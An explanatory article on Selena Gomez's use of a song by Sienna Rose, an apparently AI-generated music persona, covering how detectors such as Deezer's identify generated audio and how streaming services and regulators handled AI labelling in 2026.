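# Selena Gomez's use of a song by the AI-generated singer Sienna Rose, January 2026

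## The singer, the Instagram post and the removal of the song

On 12 January 2026 the American singer and actor Selena Gomez posted photographs from the Golden Globe Awards on Instagram, set to "Where Your Warmth Begins", a song by an act called Sienna Rose. Within about two days the song had disappeared from the post, and Rolling Stone and other publications were reporting that Sienna Rose was very probably a persona, an invented name, face and biography under which somebody releases AI-generated tracks. The sound of such tracks, including the voice, comes from a generative model such as Suno or Udio, regardless of who wrote the prompt or the lyrics.

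Gomez became famous on the Disney Channel nearly two decades ago and has since worked as a pop singer and actor. She stars with Steve Martin and Martin Short in the television comedy *Only Murders in the Building*, for which she was nominated for best female actor in a musical or comedy series at the 2026 Golden Globes. Jean Smart of *Hacks* won, according to Michigan Public's *These are the 2026 Golden Globe winners* (2026). Marie Claire's *For Selena Gomez, Social Media Is on Her "Out" List* put Gomez's Instagram following at 429 million in early 2024, two years before the post.

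### Sienna Rose on Spotify

Listeners found Sienna Rose mostly on Spotify, where the artist's page described "an anonymous neo-soul singer". Neo-soul brings the sound of older soul records into modern R&B, and the songs fitted the label, with soft piano under a lush voice. The A.V. Club's *The hottest neo-soul artist on Spotify doesn’t exist* quoted the page's biography, which compared the songs to "quiet confessions wrapped in melody". Some people came across the name without looking for it. A TikTok user quoted in The Star's *Is your new favourite singer AI?*, who often listened to the British singer Olivia Dean, noticed that when her playlists ended, Spotify recommended artists she took to be AI.

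Consequence's *An AI Artist Has Three Songs in Spotify Viral 50* counted ten Sienna Rose albums between September and December 2025. The artist's picture changed along the way, from a pale redhead with an acoustic guitar to a brunette and then to a Black woman singing R&B, the version that caught on. "Into the Blue", the most popular song, came out in September and had passed five million plays by the second half of January.

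Doubts about the singer began before Gomez's post, but it is unclear how long before. Stereogum, a music news site, traced the speculation to 2025. The Star dated both the singer's debut and the first suspicions to 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Consequence's report that an avatar first appeared in September 2025.

Nearly every account of the episode cites two Spotify measures, and writers have misread both. The first is monthly listeners, which Consequence gave as 2.7 million for Sienna Rose on 14 January. Spotify counts the accounts that played an artist at least once in the last 28 days. Its British team explained in a statement quoted in Hypebot's *How Spotify calculates monthly active users* that it uses 28 days so that every period has the same number of each day of the week, because listening habits vary by day. Each listener counts once, whether they played one recommended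 song or every album, so the figure doesn't support the A.V. Club's statement that over two million people "count themselves fans". The count also falls when people stop listening, and RouteNote, a music distributor, put it at about 438,000 in September 2026.

Three Sienna Rose songs ("Into the Blue", "Safe With You" and "Where Your Warmth Begins") were also on Spotify's Viral 50 – USA chart in the week of the post. The X user who set off the public argument wrote that the three songs were in "the Spotify top 50", and The A.V. Club repeated the claim. The top 50 is a different chart, and three songs in it would put Sienna Rose among the most-played artists in the country.

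Spotify said that songs were placed on its viral charts, including the Viral 50, according to whether their plays had recently risen, how often people shared them, and how many people had recently discovered them. A song with a modest total of plays could therefore rank above a hit whose plays had held steady for months. The regional versions counted only listeners in that region. Consequence wrote that the Viral 50 had once helped launch emerging artists but had lately filled up with AI acts, and gave the example of "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an AI country project, which spent weeks on the chart.

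Nobody can now check the January positions on the chart itself, because Spotify has since withdrawn its viral charts. Anyone who opens one gets a message that the playlist is unavailable, according to RouteNote's *Spotify removes Viral Charts*. Spotify now directs people to Viral Hits, a playlist chosen by its own editors. Radio Facts cited Billboard's observation that some prominent AI-artist projects had appeared in the old charts in the months before the change. Spotify had not publicly given a reason for the closure, but RouteNote thought manipulation was the most likely one.

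### Timeline

All dates are in January 2026.

- 11 January: The 83rd Golden Globe Awards take place on a Sunday evening at the Beverly Hilton in Los Angeles. Gomez attends with her husband, the record producer Benny Blanco, as American Top 40's *Selena Gomez & Benny Blanco Have Glamorous Date Night At Golden Globes* (2026) reports.
- 12 January: Gomez posts pictures from the ceremony on Instagram, with "Where Your Warmth Begins" playing behind them.
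- 13 January: An X user with the handle @big_business_ writes that Sienna Rose is an AI artist with three charting songs and that "nobody knows" it, and points out that Gomez has just used one of them for the Golden Globes.
- 14 January: Rolling Stone, Consequence, Stereogum and The A.V. Club all publish articles on Sienna Rose. The first three report that the song has gone from Gomez's post.
- 17 January: BBC News publishes its own report, for which the French streaming service Deezer confirms that its software has flagged many of the tracks as AI-generated.
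- 23 January: NBC News runs a video report on how listeners are responding, by Melas (2026), in *Is Sienna Rose AI-generated?*.

### What Gomez posted

The post was a carousel, a set of images that the viewer swipes through, and the song played in the background. Instagram users can add a song from the app's music library to a post without contacting the artist.

The post came after the ceremony, since its pictures were of the ceremony, although some retellings place it before. It probably went up on 12 January. The Star gives that date, but its article came from The Straits Times in Singapore, where it was already 12 January during the awards in Los Angeles. The A.V. Club provides better evidence, because its writer, working in the United States on 14 January, described the post as two days old.

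The figure of 1.3 million likes comes from the same A.V. Club article. It counts likes for the whole post at one moment, so it is a poor measure of how many people heard the song. Viewers can like a set of pictures with the sound off, and the song was gone by the day the article appeared, so some likes may have come from people who could not have heard it.

Neither The A.V. Club nor Stereogum quoted a caption or reported any comment by Gomez on the song or the singer. After the ceremony, Gomez also shared a fan-made picture that matched her, Miley Cyrus and Ariana Grande to the cartoon Powerpuff Girls, with the caption "So proud of my ladies I grew up with!" This picture is easy to confuse with the post that used the song, but *Selena Gomez celebrates Miley Cyrus and Ariana Grande with 'Powerpuff Girls' tribute* (Neira, 2026), which reported on the picture, does not mention Sienna Rose.

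It is not known whether Gomez or someone who helps run her account picked "Where Your Warmth Begins". Most early articles described the song as Gomez's own choice, but none offered evidence of who chose it.

### The removal

Later accounts disagree about what was removed. TechRadar's *We think it’s vitally important to be transparent with listeners* says Gomez used the song "on a post that was later removed", which most plainly means that the photographs were removed too. LaineyGossip's *Is new artist Sienna Rose real or AI?* says she used the song in a post "only to delete it later", where "it" could mean the song or the post. District Magazine, whose account differs most from the others, reported that Gomez briefly shared a video and then took it down.

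The earliest reports are clearer. Stereogum wrote on 14 January that the song was gone "from Gomez's post", Consequence wrote that the track was gone, and The Star later used much the same words as Stereogum. The A.V. Club did not mention the removal, but it described the post's likes in the present tense on 14 January, so the post was evidently still up. This evidence suggests that only the song was removed and the photographs stayed up, at least at first. The later versions look like shortened accounts of the same fact. District Magazine's "video" may have a similar origin, since a series of pictures set to music resembles one.

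The exact time of the removal is also unknown. The song was there when the post went up on 12 January and had gone by the time Stereogum and Consequence published on 14 January, so it stayed up for about two days at most. On 13 January, @big_business_ wrote that Gomez had "just posted" the song and attached an image, which suggests that the song had still been there not long before. The image may have been some hours old, however, so it does not prove that the song was still there when @big_business_ posted.

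Accounts of the removal tend to suggest a reason for it. Air Mail's *The View from Here*, which retold the story in May, said Gomez removed the song after commenters pointed out that Sienna Rose did not seem to exist. The Star also put the removal after the online discussion had picked up. Consequence, writing that week, said only that the track was removed "around the same time" as the questions surfaced. The order given by Air Mail and The Star is plausible and fits the dates, but none of the three gave a time for the removal. Even if the questions did come first, that would not establish why the song was removed.

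The sources also differ on who removed the song. Air Mail names Gomez, while Consequence wrote "Gomez or her team", and the evidence doesn't support anything more specific. Stereogum says only that the song is gone, so Instagram or the song's distributor could have withdrawn the recording, causing the post to lose its sound, but a general withdrawal looks unlikely. The same Stereogum article listed "Where Your Warmth Begins" among the songs on the Viral 50, so it was still on Spotify, and TechRadar later embedded a TikTok video that used it, from an account in Sienna Rose's name. Neither fact shows what was in Instagram's library that week, but a deliberate change by someone with access to Gomez's account seems more likely.

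## Whether Sienna Rose's music is AI-generated

Calling Sienna Rose "AI" could mean four things: that a generative model produced the sound of the recordings, that a model wrote the lyrics, that the woman in the pictures is a generated image, or that no human is behind the act. The evidence for generated sound is strong, and the evidence for a generated face is fairly strong. There is hardly any evidence about who or what wrote the lyrics, apart from listeners' complaints that they were bland. The last claim is wrong because, as RouteNote pointed out, somebody controls the Spotify account, releases the songs and chooses the pictures.

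One of these claims can be true without the others. A person can write lyrics and have Suno sing them, and a human singer can use an AI-generated photograph. Such a photograph is therefore weak evidence that the voice is AI-generated, and only tests of the audio give direct evidence of how the sound was made.

### Deezer's findings

Deezer checks the music it receives with software that estimates from the audio whether a generative model made a track. Its findings are the main evidence about the sound of Sienna Rose's music, but news outlets disagree about how much of the music it flagged. Rolling Stone, which Stereogum quoted on 14 January, wrote that Deezer had flagged "many" of the albums and songs, and Deezer told the BBC much the same. Deezer's statement to TechRadar referred to "the majority of Sienna Rose's albums". TechRadar's article said that Deezer had flagged all of the act's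 content, and LaineyGossip said the same just before quoting Deezer's statement.

"Many" and "the majority" are compatible, but nothing Deezer said supports "all". Stereogum also checked Deezer's pages and found a visible warning on only one album, *Honey on the Moon*. The warning said that the album "includes tracks detected as AI-generated", without specifying how many. Deezer may have detected the other albums before it labelled them, or it may have added labels after 14 January.

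None of these statements mentions "Where Your Warmth Begins", the song on Gomez's post, but a second company did test it. Pex, which helps rightsholders find copies of their recordings online, ran five Sienna Rose tracks through its own detector, and Handy (2026) published the results on 29 January in *Our AI Song Detector confirms Sienna Rose is AI-generated music*. The detector classed all five as AI-generated, including "Where Your Warmth Begins" and "Into the Blue", and identified Suno as the likely generator of each. The article also advertised a product that Pex had just launched, and it gave no scores and no results for human singers for comparison.

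### How the detector works

Deezer's researchers have published part of their detection method. A second of digital audio contains tens of thousands of numbers, and many music generators don't produce them directly. Instead, one network generates a compressed version of the song, with far fewer values per second, and a second network, the decoder, expands it into a full recording. Deezer's detector looks for traces of this expansion.

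The decoder works in several steps. In each one, it puts zeros between the existing values and smooths the result with a short filter. Engineers call this a deconvolution, and the factor by which it stretches the signal is the stride. With a stride of 8, seven zeros follow every value.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) derives mathematically how these zeros change a sound's frequency spectrum, which is the amount of energy at each frequency. When the decoder inserts zeros, the original spectrum stays in place and copies of it appear at regular intervals higher up. Music has most of its energy at low frequencies, and the network's internal calculations tend to add a sharp peak at exactly zero hertz. Each copy of the spectrum includes a copy of that peak.

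If the signal has f values per second before the step and the stride is k, peaks appear at n × f hertz for every whole number n from 0 to k/2. For example, with a stride of 8, a signal with 1,000 values per second becomes one with 8,000, which can represent frequencies up to 4,000 hertz, and the peaks fall at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz. The smoothing filter is typically only three to seven values long, which is too short to remove all the peaks.

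The next step copies this pattern, including the earlier peaks. Encodec, a widely used decoder from Meta, has four steps with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which together lengthen the signal by a factor of 320. Its 48,000-hertz version can therefore produce up to 161 peaks, one every 150 hertz.

The positions of the peaks depend on the strides, so they stay the same whatever music a company trains its model on. The Deezer researchers checked this by training another decoder, DAC, four times: twice on the same music collection from different random starting points, and once each on two other collections. The peaks appeared in the same places every time, although their heights varied a little.

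To find the peaks, the software averages the spectrum over the whole track. A melody blurs in the average because its notes change, while the peaks stay at the same frequencies. The software then subtracts the smooth background and keeps only a band where melody interferes less, such as 5,000 to 16,000 hertz. Any peaks in that band then appear as a row of small spikes. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, gives each frequency a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability that the track is synthetic.

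This classifier has about 10,000 adjustable numbers. The researchers compared it with a neural network that has 20 million, and it did about as well on generators that it had seen in training. The exact designs of Suno and Udio are secret, so nobody outside could match their peaks to known strides, but tracks from both did show such peaks. The classifier got the following shares right:

| Source of the tracks | Correctly classified |
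|---|---|
| Human-made recordings | 99.97% |
| Suno v3.5 | 100% |
| Suno v3, not used in training | 100% |
| Suno v2, not used in training | 99.90% |
| Udio 130 | 100% |
| Udio 32, not used in training | 39.83% |

The researchers suspected that Udio had changed its design between the two versions, which would have moved the peaks.

### How detectors fail

The same team was more cautious about such scores in an earlier paper, *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025). They passed 25,000 human-made tracks through nine decoder settings. Each copy had the same music and file quality as its original, so a classifier could tell them apart only by the decoder's traces. Their best model reached 99.8% accuracy. It also recognised 99.9% of snippets from MusicGen, a full generator it had not been trained on.

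All the "synthetic" tracks in this experiment's training set were human performances that had gone through a decoder. A flag is therefore evidence that a decoder produced the final sound, but it does not rule out that a person sang the song first. If a real woman had recorded the songs and a producer had then used Suno to turn her voice into another one, the sound would still be AI-generated and the tracks would probably carry the same traces.

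Afchar and colleagues then altered the audio in ways that an ordinary user could. After a random pitch shift of up to two semitones, the model detected only about 1% to 3% of the tracks from Encodec and DAC. White noise and heavy file compression also made the model much less accurate. When they trained the model on one family of decoders and tested it on another, its detection rate was almost always close to zero.

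In the tests on altered audio, however, the model still recognised more than 99% of the human-made tracks, so most of its errors were AI tracks that it missed. It seems to rely on familiar traces of AI generation and to class a track as human when it finds none. A flag on Sienna Rose's music is therefore much more informative than the lack of one. The albums that Deezer did not flag could be human-made, or they could come from a model or production process that its software did not recognise.

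Tests in 2026 found the same weaknesses in newer systems. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand et al., 2026), which has two Deezer co-authors, used 5,000 songs from Suno v5 and 5,000 human recordings. Its version of the Fourier method had an F1 score of 0.998 on unaltered songs. F1 combines the share of AI tracks caught with the share of flagged tracks that are AI-generated, and a perfect detector scores 1. Changing the playback speed, as TikTok users often do, reduced the score to 0.008.

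They proposed a fix based on how speed changes affect frequency. Changing a song's speed multiplies every frequency by the same factor, which shifts the pattern of peaks along a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. Their detector slides a template along that scale to find the best match, and after training on altered songs it scored 0.986 on speed-changed audio. The detector did not generalize to generators outside its training data. An older detector not trained on Suno v5 scored only 0.360 on unaltered songs from that version.

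Commercial detectors have the same problem. *The AI music arms race* (2025) tested one, and according to Dugelay and colleagues' summary of the results, converting the audio to a lower sampling rate changed the verdict on a large fraction of AI tracks. Detection is harder still on television, and *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) treats reliable detection there as an open problem. These conditions matter less for Sienna Rose, because Deezer can examine the files that reach its own service rather than having to pick a song out of a television programme.

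None of these papers tested the detector that flagged Sienna Rose. In a note published with their code in *AI-Music Detection*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) explain that Deezer's working tool combines the Fourier method with other layers they have not described, and that its results can differ considerably from the published ones. Outsiders have to rely on Deezer's own figures for the tool. SoundGuys reported a claimed accuracy of 99.8%, and Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a page for business customers, gives a false positive rate below 0.01%. Deezer sells the tool, so it has an interest in these numbers. Its researchers had themselves complained that outsiders could not check commercial detectors, citing Pex as an example.

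### How much the flags prove

The chance that a flagged song is human-made depends partly on how common AI-generated songs are, so it can be higher than the detector's false positive rate of 0.01%. If 100 of 10,000 songs (1%) were AI-generated and the detector caught 90 of them, it would also wrongly flag about one of the 9,900 human-made songs, so about 90 of its 91 flags would be right. The 1% share is a deliberately sceptical assumption, since Deezer had put the AI share of its new uploads at 34% in November 2025.

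The answer depends heavily on the error rate, as this table for the same 10,000 songs shows. The middle rate comes from one experiment in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, in which the classifier recognised 99.87% of human tracks as human. The rate in the last row is a pessimistic guess.

| False positive rate | Human songs wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged song is AI-generated |
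|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 1 | 99% |
| 0.13% | about 13 | 87% |
| 1% | 99 | 48% |

Detectors flagged many Sienna Rose songs, but the flags are not independent evidence. If they were, then even at the worst false-positive rate, 1%, the chance of wrongly flagging five songs in a row by a human singer would be one in ten billion. Songs by one act share a voice, and probably the same software and finishing process. If a tool in that process leaves peaks like those of a decoder, it leaves them on every song, so a detector could wrongly flag them all.

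Suppose that one human act in 1,000 uses such a tool, and that 100 of 10,000 acts are AI-generated. About ten human acts would then have all five songs flagged. If the detector also flags all five songs for 90 of the AI acts, an act with five flags has about a 90% chance of being AI-generated. The chance after a single flag, at the same error rate, is 48%. It is higher after five because five flags in a row are very unlikely to be random errors. Forty more flags would barely raise it further, since they could all have the same cause as the first five.

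The Pex result similarly strengthens the case, because a second company's software is unlikely to share every fault of the first. The two results are not fully independent either, since both detectors may respond to the same traces in the audio. Still, if humans made the recordings, an unusual production process must have misled both detectors and caused one to identify Suno five times out of five. It is much more likely that a generative model produced the sound of the flagged songs.

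Dugelay and colleagues nevertheless advise weighing any detector's score together with other evidence, because a false accusation can do lasting harm to a musician's finances and reputation.

### The hiss

The Star reported that many listeners suspected the music was AI-generated because they heard a hiss running through the songs. The article then cited Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal, one of the Deezer researchers, on errors that the software introduces as it adds layers and instruments. He added that these errors are "not perceptual", meaning that nobody can hear them, so they would not explain the hiss. iMusician's *Sienna Rose and the Growing Conversation Around AI Artists* also blurs this distinction by mentioning Deezer's flags and the "telltale hissing" together.

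The two may still be related. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, which Meseguer-Brocal co-wrote, notes that the repeated peaks can be heard in music as a hiss, and cites earlier work on sound generators. The peaks could be audible when strong and only measurable when weak.

Tape and old amplifiers can also cause hiss. According to RouteNote's summary, the act's Spotify biography mentions the analogue textures of 1960s soul, and a human producer who wanted that sound might add hiss on purpose. Hiss is therefore poor evidence by itself that the sound was generated, and the case for that doesn't depend on it.

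### The releases and the changing face

The BBC counted at least 45 tracks that the act released between 28 September and 5 December 2025, or about two every three days. iMusician counted 36 tracks in all. The lower figure may reflect deletions. Consequence reported that whoever runs the act had removed old albums from Spotify, while copies remained on other services such as Tidal.

Somebody with an AI music generator could easily keep up this pace. A singer could also have recorded for years and released everything at once, so the number of songs alone doesn't show whether the music is AI-generated. It is stronger evidence when combined with the persona's three different faces over the same months, the first white and the last Black. Headphonesty's *A Breakout Pop Artist Went Viral With 2.7 Million Fans* (2026) adds that the first version disappeared after it failed to find an audience.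 The pictures cannot all show one real singer, so the face is very likely part of an invented persona, but they don't show who, if anyone, sang.

VOI's *The Mystery of Sienna Rose* gives some support to the 2024 debut date, naming "Light on My Skin" as the first single and dating it to 9 February of that year. An earlier song by another singer of the same name could have ended up on the same page, or the operators could have deleted the early releases. The available reports do not settle the question. A start in 2024 would give the act a longer history but would not explain the 45 tracks or the changes in the singer's face.

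Headphonesty also found no interviews, no live performances and no collaborators who had spoken on record. Before January 2026 this meant little, since a new and avowedly anonymous singer might have none of these. The silence after the story spread around the world is stronger evidence, because dozens of songs with piano and other instruments would normally involve players and engineers who could have spoken up. LaineyGossip wondered why nobody had even come forward to say they went to school with the singer.

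### The labels and Let Babylon Burn

Headphonesty reports that Rolling Stone linked several of the songs to Broke, an American independent label. Broke also represents Haven, an AI music project whose song "I Run" caused a dispute because its vocal resembled the British singer Jorja Smith. IBTimes UK's *Is Sienna Rose an AI Singer?* also links Sienna Rose to a second company, Nostalgic Records. These links are weak evidence about whether the recordings are AI-generated, because a label that represents an AI project can also represent human singers.

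The connection with Let Babylon Burn is closer, since that act appears on *Honey on the Moon*, the album on which Stereogum found Deezer's warning. Its Spotify biography describes an independent artist from Norway who combines "self-written lyrics" with "AI-enhanced creativity". Stereogum called the act "definitely AI-generated", but by the act's own account, a person writes the words and AI contributes to the music. Sienna Rose's songs could have been made the same way, but the biography describes only Let Babylon Burn's work. It also does not show whether the warning on the shared album concerned tracks by Sienna Rose, Let Babylon Burn or both.

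### The videos claiming that the singer is real

As the story spread, accounts in Sienna Rose's name posted videos on TikTok and Instagram. In one, a woman responds to the rumours and says "I feel real". The original was no longer on Instagram when iMusician published its article, but a South African news account had reposted it. Other posts showed childhood photographs and an acoustic performance, and captions hinted at a tour in 2026.

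The videos contain signs of AI generation. iMusician described a mouth that opened without forming the words of the song, a painting that changed on the wall behind, and meaningless writing on a jersey dress. TechRadar described an appearance on a podcast that had no name, with an unknown host whose eyes wandered. Several TikTok users claimed that the videos were made by laying a generated face and body over footage of real women. One of them named a woman as the source of the footage, but iMusician treated the claims as unverified. If the claims are true, the videos contain a real person's movements, but that person may have had no part in the music.

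The statement "I feel real" is weak evidence because both a real singer and anyone who wanted to keep the persona going would say it. It is also not certain that the people who run these accounts release the music. In a later case, the R&B act Slime Dot denied being an "AI artist" in a May 2026 interview with GQ, which presented the article as debunking the rumours. GQ later added a note conceding that Slime Dot was an AI avatar, according to 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In*.

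BBC News thought that all the signs pointed to an artificial singer but allowed that everyone might be wrong. Eastern Eye suggested that Sienna Rose could be a real singer who avoids attention, uses a pseudonym or is in a contract dispute. Any of these would explain the lack of interviews and concerts, but not the detectors' results or the three faces. A singer who wanted to avoid attention would also have little reason to post videos insisting on being real.

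### Whether anyone has identified the maker

RouteNote reported in September 2026 that no verified performer had come forward as the voice of Sienna Rose, and described the operator as an unidentified person or team. The public learned more in similar cases. Telisha Jones gave television interviews about Xania Monet, the AI singer she created. The Spotify page of The Velvet Sundown, a band that drew the same suspicions in 2025, now describes it as a "synthetic music project" under human direction. Sienna Rose's labels presumably know who supplied the recordings and who receives the royalties, but this information is not public.

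## What listeners were told about AI-generated music

On 12 January 2026, listeners would have learned different things about "Where Your Warmth Begins" depending on the service they used. Deezer might have shown a warning. Spotify left it to the act to disclose any use of AI, and Apple Music had no AI tags yet. Nothing in Meta's published rules suggests that Instagram's music library, which supplied the song for Gomez's post, showed any notice.

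A service can learn that a song is AI-generated through disclosure, when someone who made, released or posted the song says so, or through detection. Detection, which Deezer uses to flag songs, works even if nobody has disclosed anything. Either can lead to an AI tag, the notice that listeners see. A ban keeps AI-generated music off a service, while a chart rule only decides whether a song counts in a ranking.

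### Spotify, Deezer and Apple Music in January 2026

Spotify's September 2025 policy let artists decide whether to use AI and promised to treat all music equally, "regardless of the tools used to make it". Spotify also backed a new standard for song credits from DDEX, a body that sets data formats for the music industry. Labels and distributors could voluntarily use the standard to state that AI had produced a song's vocals, its instruments or part of the post-production, and Spotify would display the statement. Spotify later listed these AI Credits among the features it introduced in 2026, so they may not have been visible when Gomez posted.

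The same policy prohibited unauthorised imitations of real singers' voices, a rule that an invented singer does not break. Spotify also announced a filter against spam such as mass uploads. The filter might have stopped Spotify from recommending an act that released songs as fast as Sienna Rose, but it did not show listeners a notice.

The Post Millennial's *Fake AI singer on Spotify has nearly 3 million listeners*, which relied on the newspaper Metro, reported that nothing on Sienna Rose's profile indicated she was computer-generated. The biography called her "anonymous", which a reader could easily take to mean a real singer who preferred not to be named. Spotify did not object to such profiles. When asked about background music on the service in August 2025, it told NPR that it "doesn't dictate how artists present their work", including whether they use pseudonyms (Michigan Public, 2025).

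Deezer had relied on detection to tag albums with AI-generated tracks since 20 June 2025, using a system that Deezer (2025) described as the first of its kind in music streaming. Lindsey Gamble's *Deezer Becomes First Music Streaming Platform to Label Fully AI-Generated Music* quoted the original, tentative notice: "Some tracks on this album may have been created using artificial intelligence". By January, the warning on *Honey on the Moon* was no longer hedged.

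Stereogum found the warning on only that album, so it is uncertain whether a Deezer user who looked up "Where Your Warmth Begins" would have seen one. Deezer explained in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that it tags whole albums rather than single songs to reduce errors. It also keeps every track it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so a Deezer user was less likely to come across the song by chance.

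Apple Music introduced its first AI tags on 4 March 2026, seven weeks after Gomez's post, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. Labels and distributors supplied the tags, but listeners could not see them. RouteNote explained that the information stayed inside Apple's delivery system.

### Instagram's music library

Some posts on Instagram, which Meta owns, carry an "AI info" label. Meta introduced the label in May 2024 as "Made with AI". A post gets it if Meta's systems find a recognised signal in the file or if the person posting adds it.

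Meta's written rules require a label on digitally generated or altered audio that sounds realistic, and its examples include "A song created using AI-generated vocals". Instagram gave the same example when the label still had its original name, so the rule predates Gomez's post.

It is much less clear that the rule covers a song picked from Instagram's own library. Meta's help page is written for people who share AI-generated content and does not mention the library. Meta more likely had in mind people who upload audio they have made themselves. Read literally, the rule could also cover library songs, because a post with an AI-generated song contains AI-generated vocals. But users could then be penalized for not labeling vocals that nobody had told them were AI-generated.

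Automatic labelling was unlikely to tell listeners that the song was AI-generated. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company added labels when it detected "industry standard AI image indicators" or when people disclosed AI use, and image indicators do not show whether a song is AI-generated. The photographs from the ceremony needed no label, since the requirement does not apply to images. Deezer's warning appeared only on Deezer, so it did not help people who heard the song elsewhere.

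Anyone searching the library that day would therefore probably have seen only the usual details, such as the title and artist's name. Meta could have shown a notice without documenting it, but there is no evidence that it did.

### Bandcamp's ban and Sweden's chart rule

Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to fans, announced on 13 January, the day after Gomez's post, that it would ban music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI", as Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) reported. The policy also forbids using AI to impersonate other artists or styles. In the announcement, quoted in MusicRadar's *Musicians are more than mere producers of sound*, Bandcamp called the human connection found through music "a vital part of our society and culture".

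Customers don't need AI tags on a site that bans AI-generated music, provided the site catches the music it forbids. Bandcamp still has to decide when AI has generated a substantial part of a track. Ars Technica pointed out that musicians' use of AI ranges from cleaning up a recording or suggesting chords to full automation.

Sweden's official singles chart, Sverigetopplistan, has a narrower rule. In January 2026 "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine"), by an act called Jacub, reached number one on Spotify's Swedish chart and number 14 on its Norwegian one. The journalist Emanuel Karlsten looked into who Jacub was, and it emerged that a Danish music publisher had used AI to create the track, as Townsend (2026) recounts in *Sweden's biggest track of 2026 so far banned from charts*. IFPI Sweden, the record-industry body that compiles Sverigetopplistan, then excluded the track,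 according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden’s Official Charts*.

IFPI's Ludwig Werner said that a "mainly AI-generated" song has no right to a place on the Swedish chart. Jacub's team replied that human songwriters and producers had made the song and that its feelings came from real people. MusicRadar's *It does not have the right to be on the top list* reported both positions and contrasted Sweden with Billboard, whose American charts admit AI tracks.

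Spotify's listeners learned nothing from the exclusion. They could still play the song, and it still appeared on Spotify's own charts, which IFPI does not control.

### The share of new uploads

When Gomez posted, Deezer's most recent figure for the AI-generated share of its daily uploads was 34%, announced in November 2025. Its latest figure is more than 50%, reached at the peak in June 2026.

| Date of Deezer's figure | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of new uploads |
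|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% |
| Early 2026 | over 60,000 | about 39% |
| April 2026 | not given | 44% |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% at peak |

LexisNexis reported the November count, MacRumors' *Apple Music Rolling Out Disclosure Tags for AI-Made Songs* (2026) gave the early 2026 figures, and The Star's *Spotify rolls out badge to distinguish human artists from AI* (2026) gave the April share.

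Based on the counts and shares of AI tracks, Deezer received roughly 91,000 other tracks a day in June 2025 and about 90,000, or somewhat more, a year later. The second estimate is less exact because the 90,000 AI tracks are a monthly average, while the 50% share is for peak days. Still, AI-generated music seems to have added to human uploads rather than replaced them.

Fully AI-generated music makes up a small share of listening, so an AI act with millions of monthly listeners is an exception. It accounts for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts. Alston (2026) reports in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* that Apple finds over a third of its monthly uploads are fully AI-generated but puts their share of listening below 0.5%.

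### What changed by late 2026

On 11 August 2026, Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles with a photorealistic, AI-generated identity (PPC Land, *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid September*, 2026). Whoever runs a profile can declare the persona. If they don't, Spotify can apply a "Likely AI Persona" badge, which they can appeal. Its reviewers start with the profiles that have the largest audiences (The Next Web, *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*). By 20 October, Spotify had badged thousands of profiles (Stereogum, *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges*, 2026).

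Spotify also leaves badged acts out of its recommendations unless a listener has shown interest in them, for instance by following them. A badge would have made Sienna Rose much less likely to reach people who had not looked for the act.

Sienna Rose has three photorealistic faces and a large audience, and so seems to be the kind of act the badge was meant for, but it is not clear whether Spotify has applied one. A badge would describe the singer's identity, not the song. According to Spotify's help page *AI Persona Badging*, an act with the badge may release human-made music, AI-generated music or a mix. In October, the page still listed badges beside individual songs in playlists as "coming soon", although Spotify had promised them for mid-September.

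Apple moved from voluntary to compulsory disclosure of AI use. On 20 August it told labels and distributors that they must tag any release in which AI created "a material portion" of the content. It said listeners would see a "Made With AI" label later in the year but gave no date, according to The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs*. YouTube Music began adding an AI label to its player in October, Li (2026) reported in *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen*.

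Deezer, which already tagged albums, gave listeners more ways to use its detection. In June it released a tool that checks playlists from other major streaming services, so Spotify users can now look for AI-generated songs that Spotify does not tag. In October it promised that before the end of the year it would add a switch to remove AI-generated music from search results. By then it had detected more than 42 million such tracks, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

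Meta's main addition was an optional "AI creator" label for Instagram accounts. Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* noted that this label states that a profile posts AI-generated or AI-modified content, whereas "AI info" indicates only that a post may contain some. The label appears on the creator's own profile and posts. If the people behind Sienna Rose adopted it, it would not appear when someone else used their song in a carousel, so a user choosing background music on Instagram is probably no better informed than in January.

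### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets transparency duties that have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must mark their output, including audio, in a machine-readable form. Generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explained in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

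The marking duty applies to songs, so if Suno generated a new Sienna Rose track for release in Europe today, it would have to mark the file. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), American companies are covered when their output reaches users in the EU, and fines can be as high as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The mark is machine-readable, so listeners would see a notice only if a streaming service or Instagram read the mark and chose to display one. Article 50 does not require a service that merely carries the song to do so.

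The Act separately requires the person or business using the generator to add visible labels. For audio and images, this duty covers only deepfakes, which the Act defines as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. That definition would easily cover a song that cloned a famous singer's voice but is a poor fit for a persona modelled on nobody in particular. A regulator or court might still read it more widely. For evidently artistic works, the Act lets the user disclose in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

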